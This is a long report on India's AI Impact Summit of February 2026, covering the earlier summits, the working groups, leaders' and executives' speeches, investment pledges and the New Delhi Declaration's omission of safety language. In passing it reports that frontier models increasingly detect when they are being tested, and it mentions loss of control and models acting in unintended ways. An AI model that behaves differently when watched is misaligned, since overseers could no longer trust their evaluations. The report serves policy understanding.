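# India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 in New Delhi

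## From Bletchley Park to New Delhi: how the agenda moved from safety to impact, 2023 to early February 2026

The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the fourth in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom began the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it continued in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. India was the first host from the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). The summits bring together heads of government, ministers, company chiefs and researchers. They are held outside the traditional multilateral bodies and their agreements are voluntary, so each host has considerable freedom to choose the subject.

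Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India an AI Impact Summit. The names reflect a real shift in focus from the dangers of the most capable models to the spread of AI's benefits, though governments had discussed both from the start.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Twenty-eight countries, including India, China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the founding text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They singled out "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and warned of its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". People might misuse such a model, especially in cyberattacks or biotechnology, or lose control of it because it did not behave as its makers intended. The governments promised to build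 a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop tests and policies to address them. They also welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity and close the digital divide. India's later agenda gave more weight to these development goals, which had been part of the summit series from the start.

In Seoul, six months later, the main promises came from companies. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, accepted the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. No Indian company was among them. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework describing how it measures the risks of its models, and would set thresholds above which a severe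 risk counts as intolerable. If it could not keep a risk below the threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

The third summit, held in Paris in 2025 and co-chaired by President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, broadened the agenda beyond safety. The Embassy of India in Paris, in *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), listed its themes as wider access to AI infrastructure, responsible use, AI in the public interest, diversity, sustainability and, last, safe and trusted governance. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union backed the joint statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but that the United Kingdom, which had started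 the series, and the United States refused to sign. A year later, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) that Macron had thrown out the safety focus and treated the summit as a trade show.

### India takes on the next summit

In his closing speech on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, Modi proposed that India host the next summit to build on the momentum from Paris (*PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*, 2025, prime minister's website). Just before that, he had asked for the Global Partnership for AI, an intergovernmental group, to include more of the Global South and its priorities. Macron's office confirmed India as the next host the same day, according to NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025).

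The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised the summit through its IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. According to Odisha Bytes' *India to host next global AI summit later this year*, the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, at first expected to hold it before the end of 2025 and already described the emphasis as "innovation-driven AI".

Krishnan gave the economic reason most bluntly in a speech that September, which the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, quoted before the summit. He said AI was probably the last chance for countries like India to "truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". On that view, missing out on AI would be a catastrophe, and a more certain one than those the governments had discussed at Bletchley.

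Other supporters of the shift cared more about follow-through. In *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, written for a defence think tank in New Delhi, Lele and Pradhan (2026) saw the series moving from declarations towards implementation. They wanted voluntary mechanisms with some accountability, and results that India could put into practice at home. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had similarly argued in *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) that the summit was a chance to set up concrete ways of sharing AI's benefits with emerging economies while making adoption there safe.

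### Three sutras and seven chakras

India gave the programme a Sanskrit vocabulary. Three guiding themes, the sutras, stood at the top: People, Planet and Progress. In the words of the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau, in *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), People stood for AI that protects rights and widens access to services, Planet for energy-efficient systems and climate applications, and Progress for growth, innovation and the building of skills. (The scheme was evidently hard to remember. The Oxford researchers listed the sutras as people, progress and prosperity.)

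Below the sutras came seven working groups, the chakras. The Press Information Bureau described each by its international aim and then, at greater length, by what India was already doing in the field:

- Human Capital dealt with training and with moving workers into new kinds of jobs. India's own contribution included support for 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI.
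- Inclusion for Social Empowerment was about systems that work for people of many languages, regions and abilities. One Indian example was Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot that answers more than 20,000 farmers' queries a day in 11 regional languages.
- Safe and Trusted AI covered transparency, accountability and shared safeguards.
- Science concerned the use of AI to speed up research, and ways for more countries and institutions to take part in it.
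- Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency looked for AI that runs on less energy and fewer resources. This matters to a country that expects its data-centre capacity to grow from about 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030.
- Democratizing AI Resources addressed access to computing power, data and models. India offers researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 graphics processors at under 100 rupees an hour, less than half of what it gives as the global price.
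- AI for Economic Development and Social Good aimed to take applications that already work, in farming, health, schools and courts, and spread them.

An Indian official or adviser led each group with foreign co-chairs. Some of the Indian chairs came from outside the technology ministry. Pankaj Agarwal, secretary of the Ministry of Power, led the group on efficiency, as IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation & Efficiency* records, and Saurabh Garg, secretary of the statistics ministry, led the one on AI resources. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, led the group on economic growth with co-chairs who included Harry Verweij, a Dutch ambassador-at-large. Elets eGov's *IndiaAI convenes hybrid working group meeting on AI for economic growth* (2026) describes a January meeting of that group in Lucknow, which combined work on the group's documents, recruitment of more countries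 and experts, and a public session that presented Indian applications as models for others.

The groups began with "zero drafts", first versions of the documents they meant to publish, and revised them after consultation. Carnegie India (2025), a think tank that ran an official preparatory conference with the foreign ministry in December, reported consultations with over 500 organisations, with sessions in cities including Paris, Cape Town, Berlin, Oslo and Tokyo. The government said the chakras had engaged more than 100 countries. That is far more than Bletchley involved, though the figure does not measure how much each country contributed.

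### The Safe and Trusted AI group and its missing framework

Brazil and Japan were the foreign co-chairs of the only group on safety, the original subject of the summit series, but the group's brief differed from Bletchley's. According to the Press Information Bureau, it was to strengthen countries' capacity to govern AI and help them learn from one another. The rest of the bureau's entry covers Indian measures: 13 projects on bias, transparency and similar problems; a safety institute that India was still setting up; and national AI Governance Guidelines that propose a coordinating body and an expert committee. The entry does not mention loss of control or dangerous capabilities.

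A week before the summit, Transformer reported two planned deliverables. One was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools for tasks such as testing models and reducing bias. The other was a "global governance framework for AI", but the organisers gave hardly any detail about it.

The Trusted AI Commons survived into the summit's outcomes, but the global governance framework did not, at least under that name. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of what the summit produced, has twelve documents, including a "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons" and a "Guidance Note on AI Governance". The Guidance Note may be the governance framework under a more modest title, but IndiaAI does not name the group behind it. It may not have come from a working group, since the magazine Organiser, in *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), attributed the summit's outputs to five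 "expert engagement groups" as well as the seven working groups.

The organisers' plans seem to have been modest for some time. In December 2025 the Safe and Trusted AI group held a conclave at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. The programme, CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, from the institute's centre for responsible AI, lists two closed roundtables of about twenty people each, one on an "AI Safety Commons" and the other on "AI Governance Guidelines". India's national document is also called "AI Governance Guidelines", and a panel the same day, with speakers listed from Microsoft and Anthropic, was to discuss how to put the guidelines into operation from a Global South perspective. Guidelines that other countries may borrow are much less ambitious than a global framework. American policy was also against such a framework. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*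 reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "global governance of AI" outright at the summit. This would explain a change of title, or the loss of the whole document, but it remains a guess.

### The dispute before the summit

Critics attacked the agenda from two sides, and the two complaints do not fit together very well.

People who wanted the summits to stay focused on frontier risk thought the programme covered too much. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which convenes governments, companies and researchers on AI safety, told Transformer of a worry that the broader agenda would dilute what had begun at Bletchley. Miailhe said that a good consultant, given seven chakras, would advise pushing one thing, or maybe two. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubted that a large meeting could deal with frontier safety at all and preferred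 a smaller forum for it. Velasco's reasoning was that an AI superpower has little reason to discuss national security with countries that don't build frontier models, and that most developing countries worry more about getting access to the technology than about catastrophe.

Abhishek Singh, the chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission and one of the lead organisers, denied that the agenda lacked focus, calling it "wide and comprehensive". Singh said it had three goals: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world, and opening up access to computing power, data and algorithms. Singh also hoped that AI companies would agree to share data on how people use their models, so that governments could plan retraining. The safety of frontier models would "remain on the table", Singh said, but "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley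 Park". Singh cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that the risks remained, but argued that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

This last point is weaker than it sounds, because the governments at Bletchley had worried about what future models might do, and two quiet years with less capable models are little evidence about that. Transformer added that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest models. Singh was more convincing about the politics, since most of the governments going to New Delhi did have other priorities.

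Some people in the safety field thought it was partly to blame for this indifference. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a governance nonprofit, called the field's failure to bring the Global South into the conversation "a flaw". Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed that mainstream safety work had not adequately included these countries' expertise or realities. Adams did not conclude that safety mattered less there, and planned to launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety at the summit with partners in India, Brazil and elsewhere. Others were satisfied for now that the summits were continuing. One governance expert, whom Transformer did not name, expected the world to be grateful for an existing forum if something went badly wrong around 2029.

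In an essay a month before the summit, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, found fault with the achievements that Miailhe wanted to protect. It argued that voluntary commitments like those made in Seoul create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before, and that they cover a narrow range of future risks and leave out labour, competition and children's safety. The second day of each summit had been given over to closed talks between governments and industry, with almost no one from civil society present. AI Now asked whether groups like itself should take part, and decided that the summit still offered an opening to contest the industry's account of AI.

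AI Now also doubted India's claim to speak for the Global South. It pointed out that these countries compete with one another for investment, and that many of them advertise their populations to foreign AI companies as a source of customers and data. India's public payments system, which the government presents as an alternative to Big Tech, now runs mostly through Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe. The government's own publicity partly supports AI Now's criticism, since the Press Information Bureau counted data-centre and cloud investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, together worth more than 5.6 trillion rupees, among the signs of India's growing "self-reliance".

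### The second International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley had commissioned a regular scientific review of advanced AI, which stayed focused on safety. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit, where its sponsors planned to present it. Bengio chaired the work, with help from more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and India.

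The report's second edition had a narrower scope than its first, even as the summit's agenda widened. The first had also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The second keeps to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a new United Nations scientific panel would look at the rest. Several of its findings bear on the argument between Singh and the critics. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing before release had become less reliable because models more often detected that they were being tested. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks of the kind promised in Seoul. The report's figures on AI use also support India's case. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across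 much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in one of the forewords that AI safety for India and the Global South is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and that it also needs fair access to computing power and data, responsible openness of models and international cooperation. Vaishnaw also discussed thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a company takes set precautions once a model can do certain things, and called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature". The one-page foreword reflects the concerns of the Bletchley and Seoul summits more than the official description of the Safe and Trusted AI group does.

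The United States did not back the second edition of the report. The UK government had listed it among the countries backing the first edition when it announced that edition in January 2025, and the text named the US Department of Commerce. The second edition's advisory panel has no American nominee, although researchers from American universities helped write the report. Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the administration objected to something in the report or was avoiding international agreements in general. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

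## The week at Bharat Mandapam, 16 to 21 February 2026: who came and what they said

### The guests and the crowd

Modi opened the summit on Monday 16 February by inaugurating an exhibition at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. More than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries took part. Entry was free, and the organisers accepted late applications.

Estimates of attendance vary. Perrigo (2026) put it in the hundreds of thousands in a report for TIME, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. Crenshaw (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, which led a business delegation to Delhi, gave a figure of nearly 200,000.

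The number of countries is also a little uncertain. Modi spoke of over 100, while Nolan (2026) reported delegates from over 80 in *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*, written for Fortune. They may have counted different things. I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in China, also gave a total of over 100, but included regions and international organisations.

At least 20 heads of state and government attended, including Macron and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026). The Pioneer's *MANAV vision to anchor India's AI push* (2026) also lists the presidents of Sri Lanka and Serbia and the prime ministers of Bhutan, Mauritius and Croatia. Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also attended.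 But some attendees told NBC News that they saw fewer policymakers than at the earlier summits.

Two of the main speakers dropped out. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, cancelled a few days ahead, and the company later cited illness. Bill Gates withdrew hours before his keynote, at a time when the press was again scrutinising his past contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Gates Foundation said his withdrawal would keep attention on the summit's priorities.

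The organisers struggled to handle the crowds. Police closed roads for official motorcades, and delegates queued for hours or missed their own panels. Perrigo reported that late entry restrictions on Thursday left Altman, Amodei and Hassabis speaking to a hall more than half empty. Bengio got stuck at a roadblock and addressed an event on the International AI Safety Report by video link. The government told Galgotias University to leave the exhibition after its staff presented a Chinese-made robot dog as their own work.

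### Safety events, 17 to 20 February

The main programme had no formal track on safety, so people who work on it mostly met elsewhere. On Tuesday the 17th a few volunteers organised and paid for a mixer. About 80 people registered and 30 to 40 came. They sat at themed tables, including one on whether to pause AI development. Several found they had been working on the same problems in India without knowing of each other.

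On Wednesday, while the main summit held a research symposium with the International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad, AI Safety Connect gathered about 250 people at the Imperial Hotel. According to Asianet Newsable, the day included nine panels, workshops and demonstrations of testing tools, with speakers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon Web Services and governments. Bengio told Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, that AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks "in a matter of years, not decades". Cyrus Hodes, who co-founded AI Safety Connect with Miailhe, complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the summits' titles and, he feared, from their agendas.

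Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, argued that the "middle powers", countries with significant economies but no frontier AI companies to match America's or China's, are not helpless, because the supply chain for AI runs through many of them. Lucilla Sioli, director of the European AI Office, pointed to the European Union's voluntary codes of practice, which 27 companies had signed, and hoped that experience with them could inform a wider framework. Amitabh Kant, a former head of NITI Aayog, was closer to the official Indian position, saying that AI that women, farmers and students do not use is "not fit for purpose".

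A workshop on "unacceptable AI risks" discussed an earlier international call for red lines, meaning things no AI system should ever do or be used to do. The participants largely agreed with each other, but the lines they discussed, such as a ban on child sexual abuse material, were ones hardly anyone would oppose, and they did not settle how to enforce them.

Some of AI Safety Connect's events were part of the summit, however. It ran a session on the industry's responsibilities on the 19th and, as part of the main proceedings, a ministerial-level panel on the 20th. It also worked with Brookings to hold a "Frontier AI Safety Science Dialogue", which I-AIIG lists as an official side event. A Chinese researcher attended the dialogue.

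### Guterres, Macron and Modi on 19 February

The heads of government spoke on Thursday. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most direct case for international rules. He said in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* that AI's future could not be left to "a handful of countries" or to "the whims of a few billionaires". The UN had just appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts, and in July it would hold the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to every country. Guterres also asked for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power, and noted that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue.

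Macron spoke next and praised India's public digital systems, especially the payment network, which now handles 20 billion transactions a month. France was moving to ban social networks for under-15s, and his main proposal on safety was that India join the countries planning similar steps. He rejected the charge that Europe cares only about regulation, describing it as a safe place to innovate and invest and saying that "safe spaces win in the long run", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026).

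Modi presented a vision for AI under the acronym MANAV, which means "human". The official text, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), spells it out:

- **M**oral and ethical systems: AI should follow ethical guidelines.
- **A**ccountable governance: transparent rules and strong oversight.
- **N**ational sovereignty: data belongs to those who generate it.
- **A**ccessible and inclusive: AI should not be a monopoly.
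- **V**alid and legitimate: AI must be lawful and verifiable.

Modi gave no mechanism for any of these principles. He was a little more specific about fake content, where he wanted global standards, with watermarks and labels like those on food. Near the end he said, "India does not see fear in AI. India sees fortune in AI," which is the line that best fits the summit's change of subject.

Modi took a rather different tone at the leaders' plenary later that day. PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that he asked companies to make their safety rules visible and verifiable, a "glass box" instead of a black one. He also raised the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment from the AI safety literature in which a machine with one simple goal uses up the world's resources in pursuit of it. His only answer was that humans must always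 set the direction, but the thought experiment casts doubt on whether they can. Still, he raised loss of control, which his own government's account of the Safe and Trusted AI group had left out.

### What the executives said about timelines and risk

The company chiefs gave much shorter timelines than the political speeches suggested. Altman said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", by which he meant systems that could run a large company or do research better than any person. He added that more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. He called this an extraordinary statement and acknowledged that it could be wrong.

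Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Altman thought the worst outcome was one company or country controlling AI. He accepted that some things would go wrong if control were shared more widely, because he wanted to avoid a single disaster that could not be undone. He therefore wanted safety work to cover society's defences as well as the models themselves, and gave the example of open-source biology models that could help people create new pathogens. He also said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, to coordinate on AI and respond quickly when circumstances change.

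Altman's example counts against Modi's earlier claim that sharing code openly would let "millions of young minds" make it safer, though neither speaker addressed the other's point. Modi's argument is good for software with ordinary bugs, since more people will find and fix them, but much weaker for a model that is dangerous because it works well. Its makers cannot take the model back once it is public, and a well-meaning developer's improvements do not change the copy that someone else is misusing.

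Hassabis said artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, could arrive within five years. Perrigo noted that Hassabis had given a range of five to ten years a year earlier.

Amodei also expected models to overtake most people at most cognitive tasks in "a small number of years". He named three risks: models acting on their own in ways nobody intended, misuse by individuals and governments, and job losses. He offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security, but he saw "a particularly strong opportunity" in studying AI's economic effects (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Dario Amodei*, 2026). One of the voluntary pledges that companies announced that day covered the same subject.

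In his most quoted remark, made during a panel discussion, Amodei wondered whether AI could bring growth of 10 per cent a year to rich countries and 25 per cent to India (Business Today, 2026). An economy growing at 25 per cent a year doubles in just over three years. Amodei conceded that these growth rates might sound absurd, and presented them more as speculation than as a forecast. Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) records that he also insisted on systems that are safe, predictable and under human control.

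Executives did talk about severe risk on the main stage, but they were also opening offices and signing deals, and much of what they said was praise for India's engineers and market. Altman said that more than 100 million Indians were using ChatGPT every week and that over a third of them were students.

### Kratsios and the three meanings of AI sovereignty

The United States replied to Guterres, and in effect to Altman, on Friday the 20th. Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists others in the delegation, including under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments and the ambassador, Sergio Gor. The delegation was less senior than the one in Paris, where Vice President J.D. Vance had spoken.

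Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the change in the summits' names from safety to action to impact, but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic, and he singled out the UN's Global Dialogue for its "general atmosphere of fear". He argued that policy based on speculative risks protects leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He said governance should be local, with rules for particular uses and sectors.

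Kratsios also said that lack of trust was one of the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States. Two days earlier, at AI Safety Connect, Eileen Donahoe, a former US envoy for digital freedom, had likewise argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they can rely on it. But Donahoe reached the opposite conclusion, that solutions have to cross borders because the most urgent risks do. Kratsios's speech had no real answer to these cross-border risks. It did include an initiative on security standards for AI agents, though industry would lead it.

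Most of the speech was a sales pitch built on the word "sovereignty". Nearly everyone in Delhi favoured AI sovereignty, but they meant different things by it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, distinguished three meanings in its *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

For India, sovereignty meant being able to build AI at home. Modi tied it to data ownership and boasted that three Indian companies had launched models or apps during the week. He also said India would add 24,000 graphics processors to its public stock within six months.

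France wanted to avoid depending on a few foreign powers and their companies. Macron said India had chosen small models that run on a phone and Europe had chosen large ones, such as those of the French company Mistral, and that "both chose independence, and both were right". This oversimplified the contrast, because the Indian laboratory Sarvam AI launched a model with 105 billion parameters at the summit, far too big for a phone. Macron did not want to exclude American models, as long as the cooperation rested on mutual respect.

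For the United States, sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", which in practice would be American. Kratsios argued that no country can build the whole AI "stack" of chips, data centres and models, and that those who try will fall behind while they wait. He urged them to buy the best parts now, keep their data at home and let their own companies develop alongside. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American firms. To support this, he announced finance from several US agencies and a new World Bank fund, a scheme to connect foreign companies to the American stack, and a Tech Prosperity Corps, an offshoot of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers. Brookings saw in this a willingness to adapt American technology to local needs instead of selling one fixed package.

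The definitions differ most over what happens if the supplier changes its mind. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, said in a keynote that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". A country that owns an American-built data centre has part of that control, but it still needs the next generation of chips and models. This dependence worried the Europeans in particular. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) attributes their doubts about relying on American partners to Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland.

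Kratsios was surely right that no country can do everything itself, and India's conduct that week supports this. India talked about sovereignty much as France did, but its deals were closer to the American version of it. The engineering company Larsen & Toubro announced a venture with Nvidia to build what it calls India's largest AI factory. OpenAI became the first customer of a data-centre business owned by Tata Consultancy Services, and the government joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains.

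### How much of China was there

TIME exaggerated when it called China "all but absent". Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation and spoke at the plenary on 19 February, according to I-AIIG. Officials from the foreign ministry and the embassy also attended. Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua scholar, had served as the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, and took part in several rounds of consultations on the group's results and the summit's final documents.

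TIME was right that China kept a low profile. IAPS found that the Chinese delegation was smaller than the one in Paris and made fewer speeches and announcements. Chen presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, backed international cooperation and praised open-source models, all of which were established Chinese positions. He did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the previous summer.

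One likely reason is that the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Beijing may also not have wanted to add to a rival's success, but the evidence for that is thin. Before the summit, an Indian diplomat described China's participation as a sign of improving relations in NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*. China later endorsed the declaration.

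### The investment pledges and the extra day

India's main gain from the week was investment pledges, the two largest from its own conglomerates. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio, pledged $110 billion over seven years for data centres and other AI infrastructure, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable energy. Google's plans included a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026), which covers Thursday afternoon's session between Modi and the heads of more than two dozen companies. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the whole Global South by 2030.

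The government gave two investment totals, and the press has used both. Vaishnaw said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and deep tech (start-ups built on new science or engineering) in India over the next two years. The other total, which IAPS reports, is more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, with a further $20 billion for deep-tech ventures listed separately.

The two totals probably measure different things. The $250 billion appears to include pledges with any deadline, and Reliance and Adani alone account for $210 billion of it. The $200 billion is a forecast of the investment that will arrive by early 2028. If the two conglomerates spread their spending evenly, they would invest only a little over $50 billion between them by then, and other investors would have to provide nearly $150 billion. That makes the forecast more ambitious than the larger total. For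 comparison, Kratsios told the summit that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone.

The summit was due to end on Friday the 20th, but the organisers kept the exhibition open for another day because so many people wanted to see it. Diplomats also needed the extra day for the New Delhi Declaration, which delegates had expected on Friday and the government released late on Saturday.

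## The declaration and the company commitments: what was agreed and what has been done since

### Seven headings and their outputs

The New Delhi Declaration has fewer than 1,000 words. The official text, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a preamble, a heading for each of the seven chakras and a conclusion. Under each heading, the governments agree that a subject is important and acknowledge something produced by the working group on that subject.

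The table lists these outputs and the verb the governments used for each. The last column gives the number of countries that also endorsed each individual output, where known. The count for resilience comes from Organiser, and the others come from *India AI Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research (CPPR) in Kochi.

| Heading | Output | Verb | Separate endorsements |
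|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | take note of | 22 countries |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons | take note of | not known |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | recognize | 22 countries and UNICEF |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | take note of | not known |
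| Access for Social Empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | take note of | 20 countries and UNICEF, for a related Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI |
| Human Capital | Guiding principles for reskilling; playbook on AI workforce development | take note of | 24 countries, for the principles |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI; playbook on infrastructure | recognize (principles), take note of (playbook) | 22 countries, for the principles |

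These verbs commit a government to almost nothing. In diplomatic usage, a state that "takes note of" a document acknowledges that it exists. The UN General Assembly treats the phrase as neutral, which makes it useful when some delegations dislike a document but don't want to block it. "Recognize" is a little warmer, since it accepts that something is true or has value, but it creates no duty either. The governments went furthest on efficiency, where they recognized that the principles "would guide us" towards resilient and efficient systems, though those principles have "Voluntary" in their title.

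The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration and "non-binding" three times. The governments say very little about what they will do. They will "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI can serve humanity, and they remain committed to "advancing our shared aspirations". The text sets no deadline or budget and creates no body to check progress.

This helps explain why 90 countries could endorse the declaration when only about a quarter as many signed any one output with a known number of signatories. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 25 countries and international organisations for the Charter, instead of 22, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India. Some may have signed later. The United States is not among the endorsers of the Trusted AI Commons, but Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Nigeria are. Nigeria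 is not on the declaration's own list. The European Union endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some outputs that it thought duplicated UN work, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group.

### The missing words

Two of the headings differ from the names of the working groups in a telling way. "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". The rest of the text follows suit. The words "safety", "risk", "frontier", "human rights" and "governance" do not appear anywhere in it. Nor do "inclusive" and "sustainable", the two adjectives in the title of the Paris statement. (In one of the Carnegie India essays, the declaration centres on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance". Apart from "AI", the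 only one of those words in the text is "voluntary".)

Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Governments in Paris still agreed that AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", despite the summit's reputation for having dropped the subject. They also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits by name (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The New Delhi Declaration does not mention any earlier summit.

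American objections are the most likely reason for the missing words. DGA Group thought the hosts had softened some provisions under outside pressure, but did not say from whom. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement and in June 2025 removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, but it endorsed this declaration. This explanation is an inference, though, and India had its own reasons for talking less about danger.

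The change from "safe" to "secure" means less on its own than it seems. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and institutes of this kind still test models for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A declaration about security could have covered much of what worried the governments at Bletchley, but this one describes no harms.

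The New Delhi declaration differs most from the Bletchley Declaration in its treatment of the companies that build AI. At Bletchley, the governments named the harms they feared and held that developers of the most capable models had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", but did not specify which harms companies should prevent.

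IndiaAI's list of outcomes leaves the origin of the "Guidance Note on AI Governance" unclear, but the declaration's text under the heading on secure AI helps to explain it. There, the governments recognise the Trusted AI Commons "as well as its voluntary guidance note". This is probably the same document. If so, it came from the Safe and Trusted AI group and is probably what remains of the "global governance framework" that the organisers had planned.

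### A text settled before the summit opened

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that officials in Brussels circulated to the member states on 10 February, six days before the summit began. The adopted text differs from it only in copy-editing, so the week's speeches changed nothing of substance. "Complimentarily" became "complementarity", "work to fostering" became "work to foster", "centered" became "centred", and one sentence gained a comma. The blank spaces for the number and names of the endorsing countries were also removed. The version the Council sent out for endorsement on 13 February still had the misprints.

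The cover note of 10 February calls the draft declaration "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, but none appears to be public. According to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), the European Commission notified member states in mid-January that it intended to start talks on a declaration. If the Commission gave this notice before starting talks, the European part of the negotiation took less than four weeks.

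The working group was still discussing an "AI Safety Commons" at its Madras meeting in December 2025, but the draft of 10 February uses the name "Trusted AI Commons". The word "safety" was therefore dropped from the title before ministers met in New Delhi.

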